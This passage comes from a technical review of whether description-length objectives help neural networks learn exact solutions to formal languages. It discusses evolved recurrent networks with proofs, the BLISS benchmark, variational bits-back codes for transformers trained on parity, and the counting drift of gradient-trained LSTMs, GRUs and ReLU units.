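| Dyck-1 | 1 / 4 | 100 / 10.8 | 0.887 / 0.930 | 0.882 |
| Binary addition | 2 / 4 | 100 / 79.4 | 0 / 0.721 | 0 |

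On a^n b^n, the ordinary networks did much worse than their accuracies suggest. A network that never predicts the end of a string would also score 99.8% on these test strings. The best ordinary network has a loss of 0.510, compared with 0.516 for a network that remembers only the last symbol, so on long strings it was about as good as a network that doesn't count at all. On Dyck-1, accuracy understates how well the LSTM did. Its loss is only 5% above the optimum, so its 10.8% accuracy probably means that it gave impossible symbols slightly more than the permitted probability of 0.005.

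The ordinary networks also had very little training. Each trained on the whole training set as a single batch for 1,000 epochs, so it took only 1,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. No weight could move by much more than 1, which makes it hard for an LSTM to saturate its gates. It isn't surprising that the best networks were mostly Elman networks and GRUs, which cannot hold an unbounded counter in any case. The table is therefore weak evidence about what gradient training can do, though it is good evidence that the evolved networks generalize.

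The evolved networks did less well with 100 training strings, reaching 100% on a^n b^n, a^n b^2n and binary addition, but only 96.5% on a^n b^n c^n and 69.9% on Dyck-1. Lan, Geyer and colleagues note that the networks found with 500 strings for a^n b^n c^n and a^n b^m c^(n+m) would also have had shorter total description lengths on the smaller samples. In those two cases, the search failed rather than the objective. The a^n b^n network from 100 strings counts correctly, but its test loss is 0.294. A network that assigns probability 2/3 instead of 0.7 to another a would have a loss of 0.293, and 2/3 is the fraction with the shortest expected total description length for a sample of that size.

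One result counts against the objective. Among the three runs on a^n b^n c^n with 500 strings, one found a network with perfect accuracy, but the network with the shortest total description length on the training data scored 97.6% on the test. Lan, Geyer and colleagues mention this in a footnote, suggest an unlucky sample as a possible cause, and concede that minimizing description length can overfit too. This was the only task, at either training size, where selecting by training score missed a network with perfect accuracy.

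### A proof for every n

The evolved a^n b^n network is the one with seven numbers that Abudy and colleagues later used as a starting point. The a^n b^n c^n network is more interesting because it needs two counters. Counter A goes down by 1 on every a and up by 1 on every other symbol, including the start marker. Counter B goes up by 2/3 on every c and down by 1/3 on everything else. The four outputs depend on the counters and the current symbol:

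- The output for a is 1 after the start marker, 7/3 after an a, and 0 otherwise.
- The output for b is 1 while counter A is at 0 or below, and 0 otherwise.
- The output for c is always about 0.0000003, the sigmoid of −15.
- The output for the end marker equals counter B, plus 1 if the current symbol is a c.

The outputs become probabilities in the same way as in the a^n b^n network. The proof consists of working out these values for every situation that can occur in a correct string:

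| Symbol just read | Counter A | Counter B | Output for end | Output for a | Output for b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 | a |
| k-th a | 1 − k | −(k + 1)/3 | −(k + 1)/3 | 7/3 | 1 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| k-th b, k < n | k + 1 − n | −(n + k + 1)/3 | −(n + k + 1)/3 | 0 | 1 | b |
| n-th b | 1 | −(2n + 1)/3 | −(2n + 1)/3 | 0 | 0 | c |
| k-th c, k < n | k + 1 | (2k − 2n − 1)/3 | 2(k + 1 − n)/3 | 0 | 0 | c |
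| n-th c | n + 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | end |

The network uses counter A to detect when the number of b's equals the number of a's. Counter B compares the c's with the a's and b's together, so each c counts twice as much as an a or a b. After the n-th b and until the n-th c, the only positive output is the tiny one for c, so dividing by the sum turns it into 1. The output for the end marker rises above zero only at the n-th c, where it exceeds the output for c.

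The formulas contain n and k as variables, so the six rows cover strings of every length. The error in every probability is below one in a million. The table lists only correct strings, but it also shows that the network rejects incorrect ones, because an incorrect string departs from the correct ones at some symbol, and the network gives that symbol almost no probability.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which matters more here than for a^n b^n, where the network's counter holds whole numbers. At the next-to-last c, the output for the end marker has to be exactly 0, because the output for c is only 0.0000003. Computers cannot store thirds exactly, and 32-bit numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so rounding in 32-bit arithmetic could make this network end a string one c too early even when n is below 20. The errors are far smaller in 64-bit arithmetic, and the network's perfect score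 up to n of about 1,000 shows that the test was precise enough.

The proof for binary addition is also short. One hidden unit adds the two current digits and the carry, and another halves that sum and rounds down to get the next carry. The output is the sum minus twice the new carry, so by induction every digit is correct.

Two of the other networks have proofs and count correctly, but their probabilities are not exact in the strict sense that Abudy and colleagues later used. The a^n b^m c^(n+m) network needs only one counter because it counts a's and b's together as symbols other than c. But it gives the end marker a probability of 0.4% before the string has begun, and at the true end it gives another c about 0.5%. For Dyck-1, the theorem proves only that the network never closes a bracket when none is open and never ends a string while one is. The probability of a new opening bracket should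 always be 30%, but in this network it is one third when no bracket is open and falls to about 3% when 50 are open. Lan, Geyer and colleagues note that such depths are very rare.

### The search that missed the stack

Dyck-2 needs a stack, so Lan, Geyer and colleagues built a stack network by hand to make sure the search space contained one. Counting inputs and outputs, it has 23 units, compared with 7 to 10 in the evolved networks for the simpler tasks. They added multiplication units and remainders to the available parts, doubled the population, and increased the training set to 20,000 strings so that a larger network's better fit to the data could outweigh its longer description.

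The search did not find a stack. Its best network had a total description length of 148,497 bits, against 147,804 for the hand-built one. It gave impossible symbols a probability below 0.005 at 99.3% of steps, compared with 89.0% for the best ordinary network. Both networks had a loss of 1.19 bits per symbol, close to the optimum of 1.18. The hand-built network has the shorter total, so the objective ranks it correctly above the network the search found, and the failure came from the search. Abudy and colleagues later gave the same explanation.

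Lan, Geyer and colleagues suggest that the problem may be "deceptive", a term from research on evolutionary algorithms for tasks in which good intermediate solutions do not lead to the best one. A stack needs parts that push, store, pop and read the top item, and it may be useless until all of them work. If so, a half-built stack poses the same difficulty as the half-built counter, but many times greater. They also suggest letting the search add a whole stack in one change, which would probably work but would give the search the hardest part of the answer.

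This does not show that the objective always favours the exact network, because in the later experiment with 500 strings an inexact Dyck-2 network scored better than the exact stack. At the rates estimated from that experiment, the original study's 20,000 strings were probably enough for the exact stack to score better.

### A score for learning much from little

Studies of formal languages had used such different training sets and measures that nobody could compare their results. Lan and colleagues proposed a common score in their 2023 benchmark, BLISS. A model's score is the largest number b for which it can train on 1,000/b strings and then get the next 1,000 × b strings right, starting just after the longest training string. A model that learns from 250 strings and gets the next 4,000 right has a score of at least 4. Lan and colleagues tested training sets of 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 strings,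 so a model scores 1, 2, 4 or 10, or "below 1" if it fails at every size.

They compared four kinds of model. The first was an ordinary LSTM. Two others, from earlier work by Suzgun and colleagues, add an external memory to a recurrent network. The Stack-LSTM has a stack, and the Baby-NTM has a memory it can rearrange more freely. The fourth was the evolved network trained on description length, now limited to linear, ReLU and tanh units. In each cell below, the score before the slash allows errors at 0.5% of the scored steps (or, for the Dyck languages, probabilities of up to 0.005 for impossible symbols), and the score after it allows none.

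| Language | LSTM | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 10 / <1 | 10 / <1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| a^n b^n c^n | <1 / <1 | 2 / <1 | 10 / <1 | <1 / <1 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | <1 / <1 | 1 / <1 | 4 / <1 | <1 / <1 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | <1 / <1 | 10 / <1 | 4 / <1 | 4 / 4 |
| Dyck-1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | 2 / 2 |
| Dyck-2 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 |

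The lenient scores are almost no evidence of counting, since always predicting another b is enough to pass on long strings of a^n b^n. The Stack-LSTM and the Baby-NTM both score 10, although their memories had only 2,050 places, too few to store one item for each a in a string with n = 10,000.

The strict scores are more informative but not entirely fair. With 2,050 places, a model that stores one item per a cannot score above 2 on a^n b^n. For the Dyck languages, the strict test requires a probability of exactly zero for impossible symbols, which a softmax cannot give. This requirement did not change any result, because the models with a softmax had already failed the lenient test.

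The best result in the table is for the evolved a^n b^n network. After training on 100 strings with at most 20 a's, it was right on every string up to n = 35,000, the largest n tested. It has one hidden ReLU unit and no step functions, so the earlier success did not depend on unusual parts. The Baby-NTM was the only other model to get a strict score on this language, and it needed ten times as many training strings.

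Lan and colleagues attribute the failures of the evolved networks mainly to the search. This seems right for a^n b^n c^n, which the original search had solved with 500 strings and a larger choice of activation functions. On 500 strings, two counters save almost 3,000 bits. Abudy and colleagues later presented an exact network for this language that uses smooth activation functions and has weights that take about 600 bits. A network of that size would save far more bits than it takes to encode, but the search would have to find it.

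Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't identify an exact network. If a model becomes perfect, the score shows only how much data that took. It also rewards small training sets, though a benchmark doesn't have to. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) introduced FLaRe, a collection of languages. Each language has a fixed training set of 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and a validation set with strings of up to 80. The paper's results show how architectures differ when data are plentiful, but not how much data each one needs.

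### Objective, architecture and search all change at once

*Simplicity-Based Language Modeling Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lan, 2024) distinguishes three components of a learning system: the space of possible solutions, the objective and the search algorithm. The evolved and ordinary networks differ in all three, both in the original study's main comparison and in the benchmark. The evolved networks can have any structure, minimize description length, and come from a search through billions of candidates. The ordinary networks have a fixed structure and are trained by gradient descent to minimize cross-entropy, with or without a penalty. The evolved networks can also output a probability of exactly zero. Better generalization could come from any of these differences.

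Several other experiments hold some of the components fixed:

| Experiment | Objective | Possible networks | Search | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved against ordinary networks, including the benchmark | differs | differ | differs | random |
| Objective test in the original study (a^n b^n only) | differs | same | same | random |
| Hand-built and trained LSTMs | differs | same | none | – |
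| Genetic algorithm of Abudy and colleagues | differs | same | same | exact network |

The objective test is the only one of these that isolates the objective in a search from random networks. Lan, Geyer and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm on a^n b^n with five objectives:

| Objective | Training loss | Test loss | Hidden units | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network length alone | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
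| cross-entropy alone | 0.373 | infinite | 126 | 299 |
| cross-entropy with L1 | 0.376 | 0.553 | 6 | 23 |
| cross-entropy with L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| description length | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

With network length alone, the search returned an empty network that gives each of the three symbols a probability of one third. Cross-entropy alone produced a large network that gives some correct symbols zero probability. Adding an L1 or L2 penalty to cross-entropy kept the networks much smaller, but the L2 network still ruled out correct symbols, and the L1 network had a higher loss on long strings than a network that doesn't count. Only description length led to the optimum. This is the best evidence in the original study that the objective matters, but the experiment covers only one language, and the researchers do not report how strong the penalties were or whether they tried several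 values.

The 2024 LSTM study does not include a search. The experiments that start from exact networks test whether a search moves away from the exact network, so they don't show whether a search from random networks would find it. None of these studies combines description length with gradient descent. Lan calls minimizing description length "a hard optimization problem" that limits the results to small tasks.

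As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the searches or scores on the benchmark. The 2024 and 2025 studies share three authors with the original. The code and data are public, so others may have used them without publishing the results.

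## Transformers and differentiable description-length objectives

The genetic algorithm in those studies works on networks with a few dozen connections. A transformer has far too many weights for a search by random changes to be practical, so training one on description length requires a differentiable version of |H|. Shaw et al. built such a version and tested it on parity. As before, numbers without a named source are new calculations.

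### Two-part codes and priors

Shaw et al. treat |H| + |D:H| as the length of a message from a sender, Alice, to a receiver, Bob. Both have the training inputs X, but only Alice has the labels Y. In this two-part code, Alice first sends a network with weights h and then the labels, which takes

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h)

bits. The second term is |D:H|. In the first term, which is |H|, α is the prior, a probability distribution over weights on which Alice and Bob have agreed. An outcome with probability 2^−k takes k bits to send, so every prior defines a description length and every prefix code defines a prior. The fraction code, for example, corresponds to a prior in which a weight of 1 has probability 2^−7 and a weight of 0.337 has probability 2^−41.

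A smooth prior would make |H| differentiable, but any single real number has probability zero under it, so Alice would need infinitely many bits to send a weight exactly. She has to round the weight, and the number of digits she keeps should depend on how precise the network needs it to be.

### Getting bits back

A variational code leaves the rounding to the optimizer. For each weight, Alice chooses a distribution β, narrow if the value matters and wide if it doesn't, and sends a random draw from it. Hinton and van Camp argued in 1993 that part of the cost of this draw comes back to her. *Variational Hyper-Encoding Networks* (2020) gives the steps:

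1. Alice has some unrelated bits to send as well. She uses them to pick the draw h from β, which uses up −log₂ β(h) of them.
2. She sends h with the code that belongs to the prior, which takes −log₂ α(h) bits, and then the labels.
3. Bob decodes h and the labels. He now has all of Alice's data, so he can work out β for himself.
4. From β and h, he reconstructs the unrelated bits that made Alice pick this draw.

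Because the message also carries the unrelated bits at no extra length, Alice subtracts their number from the total. Averaged over draws, the description length of the weights is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of β from α, and the objective is this KL term plus the expected number of bits for the labels.

A weight that the network doesn't use adds no bits, because Alice can set its β equal to the prior. The more precisely the network needs a weight, the more bits it takes. Under a bell-shaped prior with standard deviation 1, a weight near 0 takes 2.6 bits if its β has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each further decimal digit adds 3.3 bits. Both terms change smoothly with β, so gradient descent can lower them, using random draws of the weights to estimate the slope.

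### A prior with several peaks

With a single Gaussian prior, this code favours weights near zero, much as an L2 penalty does. Shaw et al. instead use a mixture of Gaussians shared across a group of weights, and they train each Gaussian's mean, width and mixing proportion along with the network.

They illustrate the difference with one weight whose sign has to carry one bit. If the prior has narrow peaks at −1 and 1, the weight's description length is exactly one bit. Under a single Gaussian, the weight has to lie far enough from zero, relative to its uncertainty, for Bob to read the sign correctly. This needs a minimum of 1.7 bits for an error rate of one in a thousand and 2.3 bits for one in a million. A single Gaussian therefore uses more bits than necessary, though by a fairly modest factor.

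The best mixture for a group of weights has one narrow peak for each distinct value, and encoding each weight then takes −log₂ of the share of weights with that value, in bits. If 900 of 1,000 weights are 0, 50 are 20 and 50 are −20, the whole group takes 569 bits. A weight takes few bits if its value is common, whatever the value's size or number of digits. Under the fraction code, the number of bits for a value doesn't depend on how often it occurs.

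This changes the result for the hand-built LSTM for a^n b^n. Under the fraction code, a version with one forget-gate bias of 7 instead of 127 had a shorter description than the exact network, although it miscounts. The exact network's 96 recurrent weights take only four distinct values, and one shared mixture prior encodes them in about 85 bits. Changing one 127 to 7 would add 4.5 bits, plus the bits needed to describe an extra peak in the prior, so the exact network now has the shorter description. Changing every 127 to 7 would leave the description length of the weights unchanged, so the comparison would depend only on how well each network fits the data. But nobody seems to have trained or scored an LSTM with this objective.

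### Earlier differentiable codes

Differentiable description-length objectives build on older work. Nowlan and Hinton proposed a mixture prior for weights in 1992, and Graves in 2011 and Blundell and colleagues in 2015 made variational codes practical for gradient training. An L0 penalty, which counts the non-zero weights, provides no useful gradient, so researchers give each weight a trainable probability of being present. In 2017, Louizos and colleagues used a variational objective to remove weights from trained networks, a method they called Bayesian compression. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) notes that the bits-back argument motivates this method, but the compressed networks are larger than the KL term implies.

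These codes work well for compressing networks and measuring complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), for instance, uses one to measure how complex a classifier must be to read a property out of another network's activations. The codes have been disappointing for improving generalization. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that on two standard image datasets, the networks with the shortest variational codes were smaller than ordinary ones but had low test accuracy. Shaw et al. suggest that the earlier codes may be unable to describe some regularities briefly even when optimized perfectly, or that gradient descent may fail to reach the minimum. Their theory addresses the first possibility, and their experiments mostly illustrate the second.

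### What asymptotic optimality promises

The theory compares a code for networks with the shortest program for the same function, whose length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a fixed-size interpreter can translate one language into another. A family of codes for transformers is asymptotically optimal if, for every limit on time and memory, its shortest description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than the shortest one that uses a program within the limit. The constant must not depend on the dataset or the limit.

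Shaw et al. prove that such a family exists by building a transformer that acts as an interpreter. Extra tokens in front of the input hold a program of z bits, and the rest of the weights execute it, one step every few layers. With narrow peaks at −1 and 1 in the prior, each program bit costs one bit. The unused tokens cost nothing because their β equals the prior. All layers share one set of weights, so a longer running time adds nothing to the description. Without some of these features, the bound on the description gets worse (S is the memory limit and T the time limit):

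| Features of the code | Bits for a program of z bits, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to few values, adjustable number of program tokens, shared layers | z + log₂ S |
| The same without rounding | a multiple of z, plus log₂ S |
| Only shared layers | a multiple of S |
| None | a multiple of S plus a multiple of T |

Shaw et al. stress that their guarantee is narrow. It applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach, and its constant matters until the data are complex enough to make it negligible. The constant includes the length of the interpreter, which would far exceed that of a rule as short as the 139-bit network for a^n b^n. The guarantee also covers only compression of the training labels, so a short program could fit them and still fail on longer strings.

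A different theorem, from *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), does cover strings longer than those in training. It concerns a learner that receives every input up to some length and picks the least complex function that fits. If any learner can generalize perfectly to all lengths for a class of functions, this one can too. Receiving every input requires a lot of data. There are about 2.1 million binary strings of up to 20 symbols, while the parity experiment below trained on 100,000 examples.

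### Weight penalties as program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that ordinary weight penalties come close to measuring program length. The proof covers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ. Such a network stores information mainly in which weights are non-zero, not in their values, because specifying one position among many takes many bits. A function whose shortest program has K bits therefore needs about K / log₂ K non-zero weights. Each adds at least δ to an L1 penalty and δ² to an L2 penalty, so the smallest possible penalty is proportional to K / log₂ K when K is large. With the right penalty coefficient λ, the network that globally minimizes cross-entropy plus penalty compresses the data about as well as the shortest program.

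This result can hold even though L1 and L2 favoured inexact recurrent networks, because Musat compares total code lengths, and miscounting only very long strings adds almost nothing to the total. The theorem also has little bearing on small problems. The published construction works only for programs of more than 65,536 bits, while both the a^n b^n network and the parity transformer below need fewer than 1,000. Even at a million bits, the construction uses over seven times as many weights as the formula suggests. Like the guarantee of Shaw et al., the result covers only global optima, and Musat leaves the training process to future work.

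### The parity transformer

A transformer processes all positions of a string in parallel. In each layer, attention heads copy information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then updates each position. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language whose compiler turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. One of its programs computes parity by passing a bit along the string. In each layer, the next position copies the bit from the position before it and flips it if its own symbol is 1. The feedforward network needs only seven rules for this, and every layer uses the same weights.

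Shaw et al. compiled this program, with the direction reversed, into a 42-layer transformer. Each layer moves the bit by one position, so the network can only handle strings of up to roughly 42 symbols. It would be exact at every length only if the number of layers could grow with the string, which would not lengthen its description.

The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 symbols, and the test strings had 21 to 40. The researchers trained with Adam for 50,000 steps, with two random draws of the weights per step. The results were:

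| Starting weights | Objective | KL term, in bits | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary likelihood | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | variational | 870 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so neither network trained from random weights learned parity in general. The four-point difference between them is weak evidence, since the table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread.

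The objective puts the compiled network far ahead, and it also passes a test that the L1 and L2 penalties in the LSTM study failed. Alice could send no useful network and spell out the 100,000 labels at one bit each, for a total of 100,000 bits. The compiled network's total is less than a hundredth of that. The network trained from random weights needs 28 times as many bits as the plain labels, so training on this objective ended at a far worse score than a useless network gets. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent (SGD) gave a KL term of 2.44 million bits and 158,000 bits for the labels, a slightly better total than Adam's, with 49.6% accuracy on longer strings.

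A badly compressed network is a weak comparison, however. A better one would be a short network that fits the training strings but fails beyond them. In the ALTA paper, Shaw and colleagues describe an obvious candidate, a program that counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is even. If the lookup covers only the counts that occur in training, the program needs 31 rules and fails on strings with more than 20 ones. Its description length would very probably be greater than that of the seven-rule program, but Shaw et al. did not measure it, and the compiler they adapted for this experiment handles only discrete variables, not a numerical count.

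### Whether the standard objective rejects the compiled network

The experiment never trains the compiled weights with ordinary likelihood, so it doesn't show that training with the standard objective moves away from the exact transformer. Even for the variational objective, the appendix doesn't state whether the compiled weights were trained further. It describes how to turn each compiled weight into a narrow distribution and how to calculate the best prior directly, neither of which requires training.

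The figures in the table suggest that cross-entropy doesn't disfavour the compiled network. This exact network encodes the training labels in 0.0 bits, compared with 25 bits for the network that training found, so its standard loss is lower as well. Unlike in a^n b^n, a network can't lower its loss on parity by copying chance frequencies from the sample, because each string determines its label. Cross-entropy doesn't single out the exact network, though, because any network that gets every training string right can bring its loss towards zero by scaling up its outputs.

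A hand-built network's cross-entropy can depend on small details of its architecture. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives a transformer for parity that has perfect accuracy but poor cross-entropy. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the activations, lets it reach a low cross-entropy, but transformers still don't learn parity well.

It's therefore hard to predict what ordinary training would do if it started from the compiled weights. Their gradient must be close to zero, so plain gradient descent would barely move them, but Adam can turn tiny gradients into full-sized steps. A weight penalty would probably cause more trouble, because the researchers had to scale up the compiled weights to saturate tanh units, and the penalty would push them toward smaller values, as it does with an LSTM's gates.

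### The prior that collapsed

To find out why training went wrong, Shaw et al. turned to a much smaller problem, a feedforward network with 16 hidden units that copies four binary inputs to its four outputs. It has 148 weights and biases, which share a prior with three peaks. The hand-set solution uses only the values 0, 20 and −10. The researchers varied how strongly the KL term counted during training and reported the unweighted bits:

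| Starting weights | Weight on the KL term | KL term | Bits for the labels | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.87 | 2,640 | 2,640 | 54% |
| Random | 0.1 | 31.9 | 1,900 | 1,930 | 63% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 337 | 100% |
| Random | 0.001 | 288 | 53.9 | 342 | 100% |
| Random | 0.0001 | 298 | 50.9 | 349 | 100% |
| Set by hand | 0.1 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100% |

The network hardly learned the task with a strong KL term. With a weak one, it learned the task, but its total was more than three times that of the hand-set network. The three peaks of the prior had merged into one broad peak in the trained network, which Shaw et al. consider a likely cause.

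The collapse happens because random initial weights are concentrated around zero, and the prior lowers the KL term fastest by fitting that concentration. Once the prior has one broad peak, no particular value takes fewer bits to encode than its neighbours, so the weights do not form the clusters that would split the peak. If the prior instead had separate narrow peaks, a weight near the wrong peak would have to cross a region of very improbable values to reach the right one. The difficulty resembles that of the half-built counter in the genetic search, where adding parts increases the description length until all of them are in place.

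The last row also gives some evidence on whether training continued from hand-set weights. The published solution has 120 zeros, twenty values of −10 and eight of 20, which take at least 128 bits to encode under any prior that the weights share. The reported figure is only 98.7 bits, so either the weights differed from the published ones, or training did continue and found a solution that takes fewer bits. Continued training is plausible because 12 of the 16 hidden units do nothing, and their biases could move from −10 to 0 without affecting the output. If that happened, optimizing the variational objective kept a working solution and simplified it, as optimizing for MDL did with the hand-built networks of Abudy and colleagues. But this is an inference from one number on a toy task.

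### Getting close enough to the exact solution

Several experiments suggest that gradient training can complete an exact transformer if the hard parts are already built. In the ALTA paper, Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention weights for parity and trained only the feedforward network, using the program's intermediate values as targets. With the seven-rule program, a network trained on strings of up to 20 symbols also worked on longer ones. When they trained whole transformers on final answers alone, every variant behaved like the program that counts 1s and failed on strings with more 1s than those in training.

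They also proved that when the objective is the error on the intermediate values plus a weight penalty, the compiled feedforward weights are a strict local optimum if and only if the rules are minimal. Rules are minimal if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change an output on the training data. A strict local optimum here means that any small change to a single weight raises the loss. Parity's seven rules are minimal for the training strings, so an objective with an ordinary weight penalty can have an exact solution at a local optimum. The result covers only changes to one weight at a time and needs supervision on the intermediate values, which ordinary training lacks.

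*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) reports a similar pattern for reversing a sequence of up to 16 symbols, with transformers constrained so that they can be read as programs. Training from random weights did not find the solution that works at every length. Training did find the remaining weights when both attention layers and the input weights of the feedforward network were set by hand, but it failed if even one attention component was left random.

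Parity may be a particularly hard case, because how simple it is depends on the architecture. Seven rules are enough if the layers are shared and can repeat as often as necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a logical language that closely predicts which tasks fixed-depth transformers generalize to longer inputs. Parity has no formula in C-RASP. If the strings contain at most k ones, a formula exists, but the size of the known one grows polynomially with k, and the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially. By contrast, testing whether a string has more than k ones needs a formula that grows only with log k. Consistent with this, transformers in experiments fail to generalize the restricted parity task to longer strings even at k = 50.

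Even a better optimizer cannot be expected to find the shortest description in every case. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* points out that even finding the smallest finite-state machine for a regular language is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Some methods may still work on particular tasks, and Shaw et al. suggest optimizers that use curvature, other schedules for the KL term, and training procedures that prevent the prior from collapsing. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used a description-length objective to train a transformer from random weights to an exact solution of an algorithmic task.

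## Where gradient training on standard losses reaches exact solutions and where it fails

Transformers trained from random weights fail to learn parity. Some small recurrent networks, trained with plain gradient descent on an ordinary loss, learn it from strings of up to 10 symbols and still compute it correctly on strings of 10,000. When networks learn to count from short strings, their counts have almost always drifted on long ones. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

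### Trained counters and where they fail

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject whole strings, and stopped each run once the network classified a held-out set perfectly. The LSTM for a^n b^n was right up to n = 256. If its readout switches halfway between two counts, its upward and downward steps differed by only about 0.2%. The LSTM for a^n b^n c^n was trained up to n = 50 and was right up to n = 100. Beyond that, it began to accept strings with an extra b alongside the correct ones, and past n = 120 it rejected the correct ones. The GRU for a^n b^n was trained up to n = 100 but failed within that range, accepting strings with one extra b from n = 39.

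The LSTMs scored 100% on a^n b^n and 98.6% on a^n b^n c^n, while the GRUs scored about 87% on both. In the test strings, each run of letters was within two symbols of n in length. The a^n b^n c^n scores are less impressive than they look, because if the offsets are whole numbers from −2 to 2, only about 4% of the strings belong to the language and rejecting every string would score 96%.

These runs stopped at perfect accuracy, but *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* suggests that longer training would not have removed the drift. The researchers trained networks with a single recurrent unit on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols for 30 epochs, and a subset trained for 100 epochs did no better. The table averages ten networks of each kind. The ReLU networks are the best ten of 30, because many did not learn the task at all.

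| Network | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 52–100 symbols | Mean first error in 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 97.5% | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | 473 |

No LSTM or GRU got any of the 100 strings of 1,000 symbols right, and the best ReLU network got four.

A counter can be far off long before it causes a visible mistake, so a first error at position 917 doesn't show that the network counted accurately for 916 symbols. The researchers also tested strings of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. On these strings, a counter that subtracts 10% more for each closing bracket than it adds for each opening one would reach zero at the 455th closing bracket, so the first error would come only at about position 955. The LSTMs mostly failed shortly before position 1,000, so their counters must have fallen to zero too early. The ReLU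 networks mostly failed at position 1,000, where the counter should have been zero and was not. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began.

LSTMs with a lower loss on short strings tended to make their first error later. Across 60 networks from different stages of training, validation loss explained about half of the variation in the position of that error, compared with 9% for the ReLU networks. The ordinary loss therefore favours LSTMs that count better, but it fell more and more slowly during training, and no LSTM became exact.

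### A counter without an activation function

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied a still simpler network, a single linear unit. It has the same weight U and steps a and b as the ReLU unit, but its value can go below zero. That value should be zero exactly when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. They prove that the unit meets this requirement if and only if U = 1 and a = −b.

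The proof needs only strings of up to four symbols. The string () must give zero, so b = −Ua. The strings (()) and ()() must also give zero, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1, which makes b = −a, or a = b. If a = b, then U would have to be −1, and (( would wrongly give zero.

For the ReLU unit, ruling out inexact weights took arbitrarily long strings. For the linear unit, a few short strings would determine the weights if the loss required a value of exactly zero, but a classification loss only requires the value to be on the right side of a threshold. El-Naggar and colleagues trained linear units on strings of 2, 4 or 8 symbols to decide whether the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones. Every unit without biases classified its training strings perfectly, but average accuracy on strings of 50 symbols was 69% after training on 2 symbols,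 89% after 4 and 93% after 8. The weights came closer to the exact conditions as the training strings grew longer, but did not meet them.

In these units, the closing step tended to be larger than the opening step, and the task itself may explain why. If the sigmoid output has no bias, as the published description suggests, an exact counter gives every balanced string a probability of exactly 0.5. Its loss on those strings is 0.69 nats, and a steeper readout cannot reduce it. A unit with a slightly larger closing step ends below zero on every balanced string, so its loss can approach zero. Longer strings leave less room for such a mismatch, which fits the trend. The mismatch also disappeared on average with three classes (more, equal, fewer) and an output layer with biases, which allows an exact counter to separate the classes.

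### Parity and the merging of states

The clearest success is in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), where van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to output whether a binary string had an odd number of 1s. The training set was all 2,046 strings of 1 to 10 symbols. They used plain gradient descent on the mean squared error, with no penalty on the weights and with initial weights at a tenth of their usual scale. The loss went to zero on the training strings and also on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

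The hidden vector after each string was treated as a state, and two vectors counted as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. Early in training there were few states. The network then formed a separate state for every string, in effect memorizing the training set as a tree. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. The error on strings of all lengths fell at that point.

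For parity, a short induction shows why this is enough. Suppose every state can be reached by a string of at most 9 symbols, and the output is right on all strings of up to 10. If the output is right on a longer string x, let w be a string of at most 9 symbols that leads to the same state. Both get the same output, so they have the same parity. Adding a symbol to w gives a training string, on which the output is right. Adding the same symbol to x leads to the same state and gives the same parity, so the output is right on that string too.

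Van Rossem and Saxe claim more broadly that training on all strings no longer than the number of states in the task's automaton guarantees a correct result. This seems too strong. The automaton for parity has two states, but an automaton that stops flipping its answer after two 1s is right on every string of up to two symbols and wrong on 111.

They explain the merging with a model of two nearby hidden vectors. Suppose that two strings require the same output after every continuation in the training data. Any difference between the network's outputs for them is then an error, which gradient descent can remove by moving the vectors together or by making the output less sensitive to the distance between them. In the model, the squared distance between the vectors ends at

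d² − N · r · s,

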